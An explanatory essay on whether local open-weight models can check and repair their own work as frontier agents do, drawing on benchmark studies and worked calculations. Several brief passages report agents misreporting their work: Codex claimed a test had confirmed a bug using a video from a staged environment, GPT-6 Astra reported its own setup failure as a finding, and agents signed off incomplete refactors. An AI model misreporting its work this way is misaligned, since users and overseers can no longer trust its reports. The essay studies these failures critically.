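# Will locally run open-weight models learn to check their own work as frontier agents do?

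## Local models, agents and what it means to check one's own work

Open-weight language models are models whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run a copy. The smaller ones run on a single desktop or laptop without an internet connection. Frontier models, the most capable ones publicly available at a given date, nearly all run on their developers' servers, and users reach them over the internet. People now use both kinds as agents, which work on a task such as fixing a program over many steps, issuing commands and reading the output. Frontier agents usually test their work before they report a task as done, and try to fix any faults they find. Will models that run on a home computer learn to do this as well as frontier agents do?

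Local models already do some checking of their own work, so a plain yes or no would mislead. A small model may run a test at the end of every task and still overlook many of its errors, or find an error and botch the repair. The software around the model may also do part of the checking, in which case the model deserves only part of the credit. *Meta's latest AI model wants to live on your PC* (Oberoi, 2026) lists recovery from errors among the selling points of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026 for use on a Mac or PC. Advertising the skill does not show how often the model recovers, or from which errors.

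### Two steps from the frontier to the home computer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. It reserves "open source" for a stricter standard, which can also require the source code, training data and documentation. A model of any size can be open-weight, and most of the leading ones are far too large to run on a home computer.

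A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output; "weights" means nearly the same thing. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. In many recent models, each layer contains a large set of sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This design is called a mixture of experts, and the parameters used for a given token are the active parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the largest open-weight release as of July 2026, has 896 experts, of which 16 handle a given token, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. Using fewer parameters per token reduces computation and so makes the model faster, but the computer must still store all 2.8 trillion because the next token may go through different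 experts.

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Developers commonly release parameters at 16 bits each, and storing them at 4 bits cuts the space to a quarter but lowers quality somewhat. The table takes the five highest-ranked open-weight models of October 2026 from *Best Open Source LLMs (2026)* (2026), a personal blog that compiled published rankings and sizes. The table adds the memory that each model's parameters alone would fill at 4 bits.

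| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 510 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 16 billion | 276 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | 40 billion | 377 GB |
| Step 5 Preview | StepFun | 600 billion | 27 billion | 300 GB |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB |

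A local model is an open-weight model that runs at useful speed on one consumer computer or graphics card. In 2026, 40 billion parameters is a reasonable upper limit. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size fills 20 GB. A top gaming graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on. Even the smallest model in the table would need about nine of these cards. Google's Gemma 4, at up to 31 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026) both fall under the limit.

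A skill that appears first in a closed frontier model must therefore spread from closed models to open ones, and from large models to small ones, before it reaches a home computer. These two changes can happen at different speeds and for different reasons. A company with a large computing budget can match the frontier with an open model of a trillion parameters, but this doesn't help someone whose gaming card can't run it.

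Estimates put open-weight models a few months to a year behind closed frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider range of three to twelve months, depending on the capability. For demanding agent benchmarks, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the lag at roughly three to six months, or about one release cycle.

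An older estimate covers both steps together. With data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. It warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. This estimate and the four-month one cover different periods and use different tests, so subtracting one from the other would not give a sound figure for the step from large to small models, and neither measures self-checking.

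### Agents and the software around them

A model by itself turns input into output and does nothing else. Casper and colleagues describe an agent as an AI that can plan, carry out tasks of several steps with uncertain outcomes on the way, and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. What makes the difference is mostly ordinary software, for which the usual word is harness. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, names four necessary parts:

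- a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result;
- tools through which it can read and change something outside itself;
- management of its context, meaning a decision at each turn about which text the model gets to see;
- at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience, such as a limit or an automatic test.

Without the loop, the model answers once and stops, and without the tools it cannot test whether its program runs. Macedo cites the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

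The distinction matters because a harness can do the checking too. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's job includes deciding when validation runs, how the agent recovers from failures and when it may stop. A harness that runs a test suite after every edit, and doesn't let the agent finish until the tests pass, will make almost any model appear to check its own work. Macedo thinks the harness is the right place to prevent agents from reporting a success that never happened when they meet an obstacle. He considers a polite instruction not to do so the weakest kind of control.

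Self-verification, more narrowly, means that the agent itself gathers evidence on whether its work meets the task and repairs the work if it does not. Testing whether a model does this unprompted requires a harness that does not demand it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used one called Terminus-2. At each turn, the model writes an analysis, a plan and commands for a text terminal, and the harness runs the commands and returns the output. Terminus-2's basic prompt contains no instruction to test a finished solution or inspect the files produced.

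### One episode, step by step

Luo and colleagues print an abridged record of one run, starting where the agent writes its first complete solution. The model is GLM-5.2, from the same family as the GLM-5.3 in the table, so the run shows the behaviour but not a local model performing it. The agent receives a file written in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The file contains an unfinished proof that addition of natural numbers is commutative (n + m = m + n). The agent must fill two gaps in the proof and produce a compiled version of the file.

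Coq builds the natural numbers from 0 and a successor operation S, where S(k) means k + 1, and it defines addition by breaking down the left-hand number. This makes 0 + m = m true by definition, but m + 0 = m needs a proof, even though it looks just as simple. The standard method is induction, which means proving the claim for 0 and then proving that if it holds for some number, it holds for the next.

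The agent filled both gaps in the proof, which gave it a candidate solution, the first attempt it could have handed in. The proof was wrong. In the base case the agent had to show that S(k) = S(k + 0), and it could assume that k = k + 0. It told Coq to use the assumption as a rewriting rule, which replaces k with k + 0 wherever it occurs. But k occurs on both sides, so the left became S(k + 0) and the right became S(k + 0 + 0), which still did not match.

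It then checked the candidate by running the compiler and listing the files. The compiler stopped at line 13 because it could not match those two expressions, and the listing showed no compiled file. An agent that skipped this stage would have reported a finished proof.

The agent used the message to work out the repair. In its written analysis, it attributed the error to rewriting in the wrong direction. It replaced the faulty lines with a command that strips the S from both sides, leaving k = k + 0, which it was allowed to assume. It also noted that the other half of the proof was probably sound, but that compilation had stopped before reaching it. Because a first error can hide others, it is worth checking again after a repair.

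The agent compiled the file again. This time the compiler finished without an error and the compiled file was there, so the agent decided to stop. Luo and colleagues checked the work independently with the benchmark's official grading program, which the agent could not see. They rebuilt the state of the computer from when the candidate was complete and ran the grader on it. The candidate failed, but the final version passed.

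An agent can fail at any of four separate stages: proposing a solution, checking it, repairing it and deciding when to stop. It can also mistake a correct solution for a faulty one and break it while trying to repair it.

The Coq task was easy to check. The instructions asked for compilation, so the agent did not have to think up a test, and a Coq proof that compiles proves the theorem as stated. Most work has no such conclusive test. Luo and colleagues describe a more typical case, a script that must wait until a database is ready and then start another program. The agent writes the script with its own small parser for the database's address. Without being told to, it tests an address that includes a port number and finds that the parser reads the host and port as the database's name. A test with only a simpler address might have passed despite the bug.

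### Three things that "learning to check" can mean

The weakest sense of checking one's own work is that the agent checks at all. Luo and colleagues require the agent to gather outside evidence about a complete candidate solution by running the program, compiling it, querying a service, or opening a file to see whether it has the required contents. They count such a check however little of the task it covers, but they exclude remarks that the solution looks correct and debugging before a complete candidate exists. By this standard, checking is already close to universal among the ten agents they tested, several of which were built on local models.

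Checking reliably is more demanding, and measuring it takes two numbers. The error detection rate is the share of wrong candidates in which the agent's own checks find a fault. Pass reliability is the share of candidates passed by the checks that are correct. Suppose an agent produces 100 candidates, 70 of them wrong, and its checks catch 42 of the wrong ones and pass all 30 correct ones. Its error detection rate is 60%, but only 30 of the 58 candidates that passed are correct, so its pass reliability is about 52%. If a stronger agent with only 30 wrong candidates in 100 uses the same checks, they catch 18 and miss 12. Pass reliability rises to about 85%, even though the error detection rate is still 60%. A frontier model's "all tests passed" can therefore deserve more trust than a local model's simply because the work was better before it was checked.

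Most users want an agent whose checking leads it to finish its tasks correctly. Detecting a fault helps only if the agent then repairs it, so the repair rate also matters. This is the share of wrong candidates with a detected fault that end as correct solutions. Luo and colleagues calculate the share of tasks solved as the share of candidates that were right at the start, plus the share that went from wrong to right, minus the share that went from right to wrong. If the weaker agent above repairs half of the 42 faults it finds and breaks no correct solutions, it ends with 51 correct solutions instead of 30.

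That is a large gain, but errors accumulate on long tasks. If a job has ten parts that must all be right, and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole job has about a 35% chance. An agent that detects 60% of its errors and repairs half of those removes 30% of its errors, which raises the chance of success to 93% for each part and about 48% for the whole job. This calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the agent checks each one as it goes. Luo and colleagues measured only checks made after a complete solution, and left checking plans and intermediate results to later work.

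## When checking one's own work helps, and when it fails

An agent checks its own work with the same parameters that produced any mistakes in it. Checking can still help if the model finds it easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one, or if the check adds information the model lacked when it wrote the answer, such as a compiler's error message. Rereading the answer adds no new information, and research since 2023 has found it much less dependable than checks that do.

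### Recognising an answer and producing one

Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but checking that 89 and 97 work takes one multiplication. Many tasks people give language models are also easier to check than to do, but not all. A model that misremembers the year of a treaty can't easily recognise the right year, because it would have to rely on the same faulty memory.

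Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from judging its own answers. In their framework, a model f turns a question x into a probability distribution over answers y. A function u(x, y) gives each answer its true score, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and J(f) is the model's average score on a task. A verifier g, which may be the same model, estimates the score without seeing the true one. This estimate is û_g(x, y), and a function w converts it into a weight. In the simplest case, w is 1 for answers whose estimate reaches a threshold and 0 for all others, which amounts to throwing the others away. The reweighted distribution of answers is

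f[w(û_g)](y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y))

and the generation-verification gap is the resulting rise in the average score:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

The gap is the gain from filtering, not the difference between a model's skill at verifying and at generating, so the name is a little misleading. The gap can be zero or negative.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right and, when checking them, accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the answers it keeps are right, a gap of 24 percentage points over the original 40%. If it accepted 80% of both kinds, accuracy would stay at 40%, however thorough its comments sounded.

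A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement and averages the results. If all the questions in the example are equally hard, the model gains 24 of a possible 60 points, so its relative gap is 40%.

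Song and colleagues tested a range of open-weight models on school mathematics problems and harder competition problems. Each model gave 128 answers per question and then judged each of its answers once. All were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The weakest models gained nothing under nearly all methods of judging, even though they answered a fair number of questions correctly. Stronger models gained consistently when they wrote out their reasons before giving a score, but some with as many as 32 billion parameters gained nothing when they only labelled answers as correct or incorrect. With the better methods, the relative gain rose steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, but the absolute gain did not.

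These results are less discouraging for local models than they may appear, because Song and colleagues classed models as small by how much computation was used to train them. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gained nothing. Llama 3 with 8 billion needs about as much memory, but Meta trained it on far more text, and it gained when it reasoned before scoring its answers.

The type of task set a firmer limit. Most models gained nothing on questions that required retrieving facts or on reasoning problems beyond their ability. Repeating the procedure helped only briefly. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, regardless of the model's capability.

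### What a test result adds

A check is informative to the extent that right work passes it more often than wrong work does. In the example above, the model accepted 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance raised the chance that an answer was right from 40% to 64%. Suppose the answers are programs instead, and the model runs tests that 95% of the right programs pass and only 10% of the wrong ones. Of 100 programs, 38 right ones and 6 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes is right about 86% of the time. The Coq compiler is an extreme case, since no wrong proof passes it.

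Tests can separate right from wrong much better than rereading can, because their results do not depend on what the model believes. A model that is wrong about the order of a function's arguments will write the call incorrectly and notice no problem when it rereads the code. If it runs the program, the error message comes from the function itself. But the model still has to choose what to test and interpret the results. If it misunderstood the task, its tests may be based on the same misunderstanding, and the wrong program will pass.

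The evidence an agent gives for its work can also be worthless. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug in a program's interface. Codex named a change, reported that a test had confirmed it, and produced a video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he discovered that the video came from an artificial browser environment set up so that the bug would appear. This is one engineer's experience with an older model, but it is a reason to look at how an agent tested its work as well as what it concluded.

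assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes a small experiment that suggests when agents overlook mistakes. The experimenters removed one necessary check from a finished reorganisation of real code, then gave agents the code and the log of the session that had supposedly written and approved it. When the reorganisation had only moved code to new files, so that the log showed the old and new versions side by side, the agents restored the check in 36 of 36 sessions. When it had rewritten 2,782 lines, agents built on 12 models restored the check in 8 of 74 sessions, and they often signed the work off as complete. Length alone does not seem to explain the difference, because agents also failed in 15 of 17 sessions on a 693-line rewrite. They succeeded in all 11 sessions on a rewrite that kept each old check as a separate rule. Having something to compare the new code with probably helped, but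 the experiment did not isolate that factor, and all the code came from one company.

### From self-criticism to outside feedback

In 2023 researchers proposed several ways to improve a model's answers without retraining it. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, using no outside information. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent writes a note on what went wrong after a failed attempt and keeps the note for the next one. The agent can learn that it failed from the task itself, for example from a test. CRITIC, by Gou and colleagues, lets the model consult a search engine or run code before it criticises its answer.

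Later that year Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models did not improve their reasoning when they reviewed it without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. Some earlier studies that reported success had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This gave the model a considerable advantage, because it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

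Since then, developers have begun training reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer and often revise earlier steps. Some methods, such as SCoRe and S2R, train self-correction directly. Models also work as agents far more than they did in 2023, so they can run tests where earlier models could only reread their answers. Huang and colleagues' finding still applies to older models used without tools, but it no longer supports a general claim that language models can't correct themselves.

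### The same error under another name

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to detect it, or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model responds to. One question asks for 1 + 1, with the planted answer 3. In Tsui's illustration, the model corrects the mistake in the user's message, but when the mistake is in its own reply, it ends its turn without adding anything.

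The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems into which another model had inserted errors, and 448 solutions to harder problems with errors that models had really made. Tsui measures the difference between the two conditions as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

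Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025, answered the trivial questions correctly 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% of the time when the error was its own. Its blind spot on these questions was therefore 57%. The average blind spot for 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5% across the whole benchmark.

When Tsui added "Wait" after the planted error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. With its optional reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B, which is small enough to run locally, recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and switching the reasoning mode on raised it to 89.4%, so the model could evidently already fix most of these errors.

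Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several widely used collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median answers contain 30 and 170 such words. The reasoning models Tsui tested had little or no blind spot. Further training on just 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced the blind spot of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 76%, so learning to self-correct does not seem to require a large model.

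The result is a weaker guide to everyday use than it looks because the errors were planted, and few models that can add 1 and 1 would write 3 on their own. Tsui also collected errors that three older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as the user's errors. The models fixed between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors, so they were able to catch at least that share. They may not have known enough to correct the rest, in which case no prompt would have helped.

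Agents may be less prone to this blind spot because a compiler's message, like a user's correction, comes from outside the model's own reply. Tsui suggests that systems in which one agent passes its output to another could reduce the blind spot for this reason. Tool output might have the same effect, but Tsui did not test this.

### Picking the best of eight attempts

Catching an error during reasoning is a different task from choosing among several finished answers. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain) tested the second task on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The answers are whole numbers, so they can be graded unambiguously. Each model produced eight solutions to a problem and then chose one itself. GPT-5.4-mini had at least one correct solution among its eight on 47 problems (54.7%), but chose a correct one on only 36 (41.9%).

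GPT-5.4-mini's judgement still helped, recovering 36% of its "sampling headroom", Jain reports, while Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. If headroom means the difference between the average accuracy of a single attempt and the 54.7%, a single attempt by GPT-5.4-mini must have been right about 35% of the time. Choosing among eight attempts then gained about 7 points of a possible 20. The generation-verification gap of Song and colleagues, which measures what a model gains, was therefore positive, while Jain's "cliff" measures the possible gain that the model missed.

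Jain also concludes that the cliff widens as models become more capable, because the stronger of the two models had the larger shortfall in percentage points. The evidence for this is thin, since it is a single comparison between models from different companies that differ in much more than capability. Both are also cheaper versions in their families, although the paper's title refers to frontier models.

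There is a problem with the measure too. Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving each problem on any attempt, and has no judgement at all, so that it picks one of its eight solutions at random. Its shortfall is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p

which is 29 points when p is 5%, 65 points when p is 25%, and 20 points when p is 80%. The shortfall first grows and then shrinks, although the model's ability to choose is equally absent throughout. An increase between a weak model and a middling one therefore need not mean that judgement is falling further behind, and a model that solves nearly everything can have almost no shortfall. The share of headroom recovered is a fairer measure, but two values of it do not make a trend. Song and colleagues, with many more models, found that the relative gain from self-judgement rose with training computation, though their models were older and had no reasoning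 training.

Jain's results on outside judges deserve more weight, mainly because they agree with other work. A stronger model from the other family raised the share of correct choices by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. On 86 problems, those changes amount to three problems and two, so they could be due to chance. But Song and colleagues saw the same pattern when they paired different models. Checking helped more when the verifier was more capable, and less when the generator was more capable. A second local model used to check the first should therefore be at least as capable.

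The models in Jain's experiment could rely only on their own judgement. An agent could do better on many AIME problems, since a short program can often find the answer by trying every case. Jain recommends external checks for systems that learn from their own output, and the evidence supports that advice better than the claim about capability.

### What laboratories report, and a test on real work

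Frontier laboratories now say that their agents check their own work. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, can build a website and check that all the features work, install and test software, and deal with problems that appear on the screen. These descriptions don't include figures for how often the model's checks miss a fault.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a user who asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to debug a program. The model took measurements, added logging and confirmed that the fix worked before reporting success. The user said that nothing in the instructions from Claude Code, the harness, told it to do this. If that is right, the habit comes from the model rather than the harness, but one user's account doesn't show how reliable it is.

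Epoch AI tested frontier models on tasks from its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones.

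A test can be of little use if the agent misreads the result, as one failure in that round shows. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Its own data contained evidence of the faulty set-up, but GPT-6 Astra reported the failures as a key finding about the models.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by humans. This preference could come from a bias towards their own work, or from poor taste that affected both their writing and their judging.

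These findings are compatible with OpenAI's description. An agent can find out whether a button on a website works by clicking it. No comparable test exists for whether a research article has picked out the most important result, so the agent has to rely on its own judgement. To match frontier agents on software, local models would therefore need to become good at running tests and interpreting the results. On open-ended work, frontier agents do not yet check themselves well enough to set a high standard for local models.

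## How reliably local models check their work today

Local models check their work almost as often as frontier models do, but they finish with far fewer correct solutions. The best evidence on why comes from Luo and colleagues, who in September 2026 followed ten agents from their first complete attempt at a task to the end of the run. Most of the shortfall came from the first attempts and the repairs. The local models' checks exposed a larger share of errors than the frontier models' checks did, but there are good reasons to be cautious about that comparison.

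### Replaying the first attempt

TerminalBench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a text terminal, and an official program grades each result. Luo and colleagues ran ten models on every task three times, all in the Terminus-2 harness. Five are models from Alibaba's Qwen family that are small enough to run locally, three are larger open-weight models, and two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are closed. Both closed models were near the frontier in spring 2026, but their developers have since released stronger ones.

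To judge a check, we need to know whether the work was correct when the agent checked it. The final grade doesn't show this, because the agent may have changed the work afterward. Luo and colleagues therefore had three language models read the record of each run and mark the command that completed the first candidate solution. The models also noted whether the agent then checked the candidate and whether the check exposed an error. They could not see the official grade. The researchers then replayed each run up to the marked command and graded the candidate, as in the Coq example. Of 2,549 replays, 2,498 produced a usable grade.

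The three judges were 77% to 87% accurate on 20 runs whose labels people had reviewed and corrected. Each label was the one at least two judges chose, or the strongest judge's choice when all three differed. This should have removed some errors, but 20 runs are too few to show how many. GLM-5.2 was both a judge and one of the ten models tested. Differences of a few percentage points between models therefore mean little.

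The table covers seven of the ten models. It gives the error detection rate, pass reliability and repair rate from the first section, plus three new measures. Initial accuracy is the share of first candidates that are correct, and the correct pass rate is the share of correct candidates that pass the checks. Final accuracy is the share of runs that end with a correct solution.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Error detection rate | Correct pass rate | Pass reliability | Repair rate | Final accuracy |
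|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (local) | 12% | 70% | 93% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (local) | 21% | 66% | 89% | 42% | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (local) | 32% | 63% | 90% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (local) | 25% | 71% | 87% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 (large, open-weight) | 45% | 54% | 93% | 63% | 76% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 49% | 50% | 92% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 49% | 58% | 90% | 67% | 71% | 78% |

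Each of the ten agents checked its first candidate in at least 98% of the runs that produced one, and nearly all of these checks gave a usable result. The Terminus-2 harness doesn't tell the model to check, so the habit seems to come from the models, though the exact percentages could differ in another harness.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.5 on every measure, so on this benchmark the best open-weight models had already caught up with closed models of the same period. The models that fit on a home computer were still behind. Qwen3.6-27B, the best of them, solved 57% of the tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B solved 27%.

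### What a passed check is worth

The earlier example of two agents with equally good checks showed that a pass is worth more when the work was better to begin with. The measured rates make it possible to calculate how much more. Call the initial accuracy a, the correct pass rate c and the error detection rate d. A share a·c of all candidates is correct and passes, while a share (1 − a)(1 − d) is wrong and passes anyway. By Bayes' theorem,

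pass reliability = a·c / (a·c + (1 − a)(1 − d))

The formula counts a wrong candidate as passed when its check gave no usable result, but that was rare enough to ignore.

Of every 1,000 candidates from Qwen3.5-9B, 120 are correct (a = 0.120), and 111 of those pass the checks (c = 0.926). The checks catch 614 of the 880 wrong candidates (d = 0.698) and let the other 266 through. In total 377 candidates pass and 111 of them are correct, which gives a pass reliability of about 0.30, close to the figure that Luo and colleagues measured directly.

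For GPT-5.5, a is 0.492, c is 0.915 and d is 0.496. Of 1,000 candidates, 492 are correct. The model passes 451 of these and 256 of the 508 wrong ones, so pass reliability is 451 out of 707, or about 0.64, which again agrees with the measured figure. The two models passed almost the same number of wrong candidates, but a pass from GPT-5.5 is more reliable because GPT-5.5 produced four times as many correct candidates.

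If Qwen3.5-9B kept its own c and d but had GPT-5.5's initial accuracy, its pass reliability would rise from 0.30 to about 0.75, higher than GPT-5.5's own. If GPT-5.5's checks were instead applied to Qwen3.5-9B's first attempts, pass reliability would be only 0.20. This is because a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by c/(1 − d), which is 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B and 1.8 for GPT-5.5.

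When Qwen3.5-9B's checks flagged an error, the candidate was wrong 99% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.5. The small model's flags were seldom mistaken because nearly nine in ten of its candidates were wrong, not because its judgement was better.

"All checks passed" from a local model is therefore more reliable on some jobs than on others. On tasks that Qwen3.5-9B gets right at the first attempt 80% of the time, its pass reliability would be about 0.92 if c and d stayed the same. TerminalBench is hard for small models, and they do better elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, Qwen3.5-9B solved 62% and GLM-5.2 solved 83%.

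### Finding an error and fixing it

Better error detection alone would do little for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model. At first, 12% of its candidates were correct. Its checks exposed errors in 70% of the rest, and it repaired 24% of those, which brings the correct share to roughly 27%. Exposing every error at the same repair rate would have raised that share to only about 33%. With its own detection rate and GPT-5.5's repair rate, it would have reached about 58%.

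That last figure is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that GPT-5.5's repair rate would hold for the small model's errors. It also assumes that a model could learn repair as a separate skill. But knowing that an answer is wrong often doesn't reveal the right one, so the agent still has to solve the problem it failed to solve the first time. An agent that doesn't know the correct format for a database's configuration file may see the error message, try three more formats and still be unable to start the database. Low initial accuracy and a low repair rate may therefore be largely the same weakness.

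Luo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between repair rate and final accuracy across the ten agents. A high correlation is expected, because repairs contribute directly to final accuracy and both depend on general ability. The correlation doesn't show that training a model in repair alone would raise its accuracy by a corresponding amount.

The label for detection also makes models look better at detecting errors, and worse at repairing them, than they are. If the output of a check visibly contradicted the task, the judges had to record that the check exposed an error, even if the agent at first failed to notice. Suppose a small model prints its output file, which has two columns instead of the required three, and declares the task complete. That counts as a detected error followed by a failed repair, although a user would say that the model never found the mistake. Luo and colleagues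 don't separate these cases, which are probably more common among weaker models. If so, part of the gap in repair exists because weaker models more often miss errors that their checks expose.

### Are a weaker model's errors easier to find?

A more basic problem with comparing detection rates is that each agent checked its own errors. A weak model may write a program that crashes immediately, so almost any check will expose the fault. A strong model's program is more likely to run and give the right result in all but a few unusual cases. The strong model also gets many of the easier tasks right at the first attempt, so a disproportionate share of its wrong candidates come from hard tasks.

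The results fit this explanation. Across the ten agents, those with higher initial accuracy tended to detect a smaller share of their errors, with a correlation of about −0.87. This is more likely because the better models' remaining errors are harder to see than because those models are worse at checking. The pass reliability of 0.75 for a hypothetical Qwen3.5-9B with GPT-5.5's initial accuracy is therefore best read as an upper limit, because a small model that produced better work would also make subtler mistakes and would probably detect a smaller share of them.

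The detection rate also covers only the first round of checks, before the agent changes anything, and agents often keep checking after that. GPT-5.5 began with 49% of its candidates correct, and repairing the errors exposed in its first round would bring that to 68%, but it finished with 79%. Most of the remaining ten points or so must come from wrong candidates that passed the first round and that the agent corrected later.

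If so, GPT-5.5 eventually found at least 70% of its errors, not 50%. The same calculation gives about 73% for Qwen3.5-9B, after accounting for the tenth of its runs that never produced a candidate. These are rough estimates from averages, and they count errors found late only if the model also fixed them. But they suggest that Qwen3.5-9B's lead in detection mostly disappears over a whole run, though GPT-5.5 doesn't clearly overtake it.

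A fairer test would give every model the same errors to find. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) came close to this in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, using 17 programming tasks from finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. They asked 15 models to write tests, without running any code, for programs the models could not see. They then ran each test on a correct program and one or more programs with known faults. A test succeeded only if it accepted the correct program and rejected all the faulty ones. In a separate part of the study, the models wrote the programs themselves.

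| Model | Programs correct | Tests that separate right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (local) | 52.9% | 34.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (local) | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 (large, open-weight) | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed, low-cost) | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 82.4% | 82.6% |

When the faults are held constant, the local models lose their advantage. Gemma 4 had the lowest test score of all 15 models, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's. This supports the view that the small Qwen models' detection rates are high in good part because their errors are crude.

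But size and general ability don't fully explain the results. Muse Glimmer wrote better tests than Kimi K3, which has more than 90 times as many parameters, and came within three points of Claude Fable 5.1, which was the best in the study at writing programs. Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 Luna were almost equally good at writing programs, but Luna's tests succeeded more than twice as often. All three OpenAI models did well at writing tests, so the difference may come from how OpenAI trains its models. If so, a local model might get much better at writing tests without first getting much better at programming. Hamdi and colleagues caution that their scores don't directly measure how well an agent finds errors in its own code.

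Their instructions also named and described each test the models had to write, which is help that an agent on a real job lacks. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) let the agents decide which tests to write. They gave six agents written specifications for 165 applications and asked for complete sets of tests, then ran these on versions of the applications that each broke one requirement. Claude Opus 5 did best, catching 55.5% of the faults. GPT-5.6 Luna, which was strong in the finite element study, came last with 19.3%.

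The reversal suggests that writing a good test to order is a different skill from working out everything that needs testing. The more thorough Opus 5 averaged 37 minutes and cost $10.56 per application, while Luna averaged 4 minutes and cost 3 cents. Egashira and colleagues tested no local models, so the scores of Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer on tests written to order don't indicate how well they would do at this harder job.

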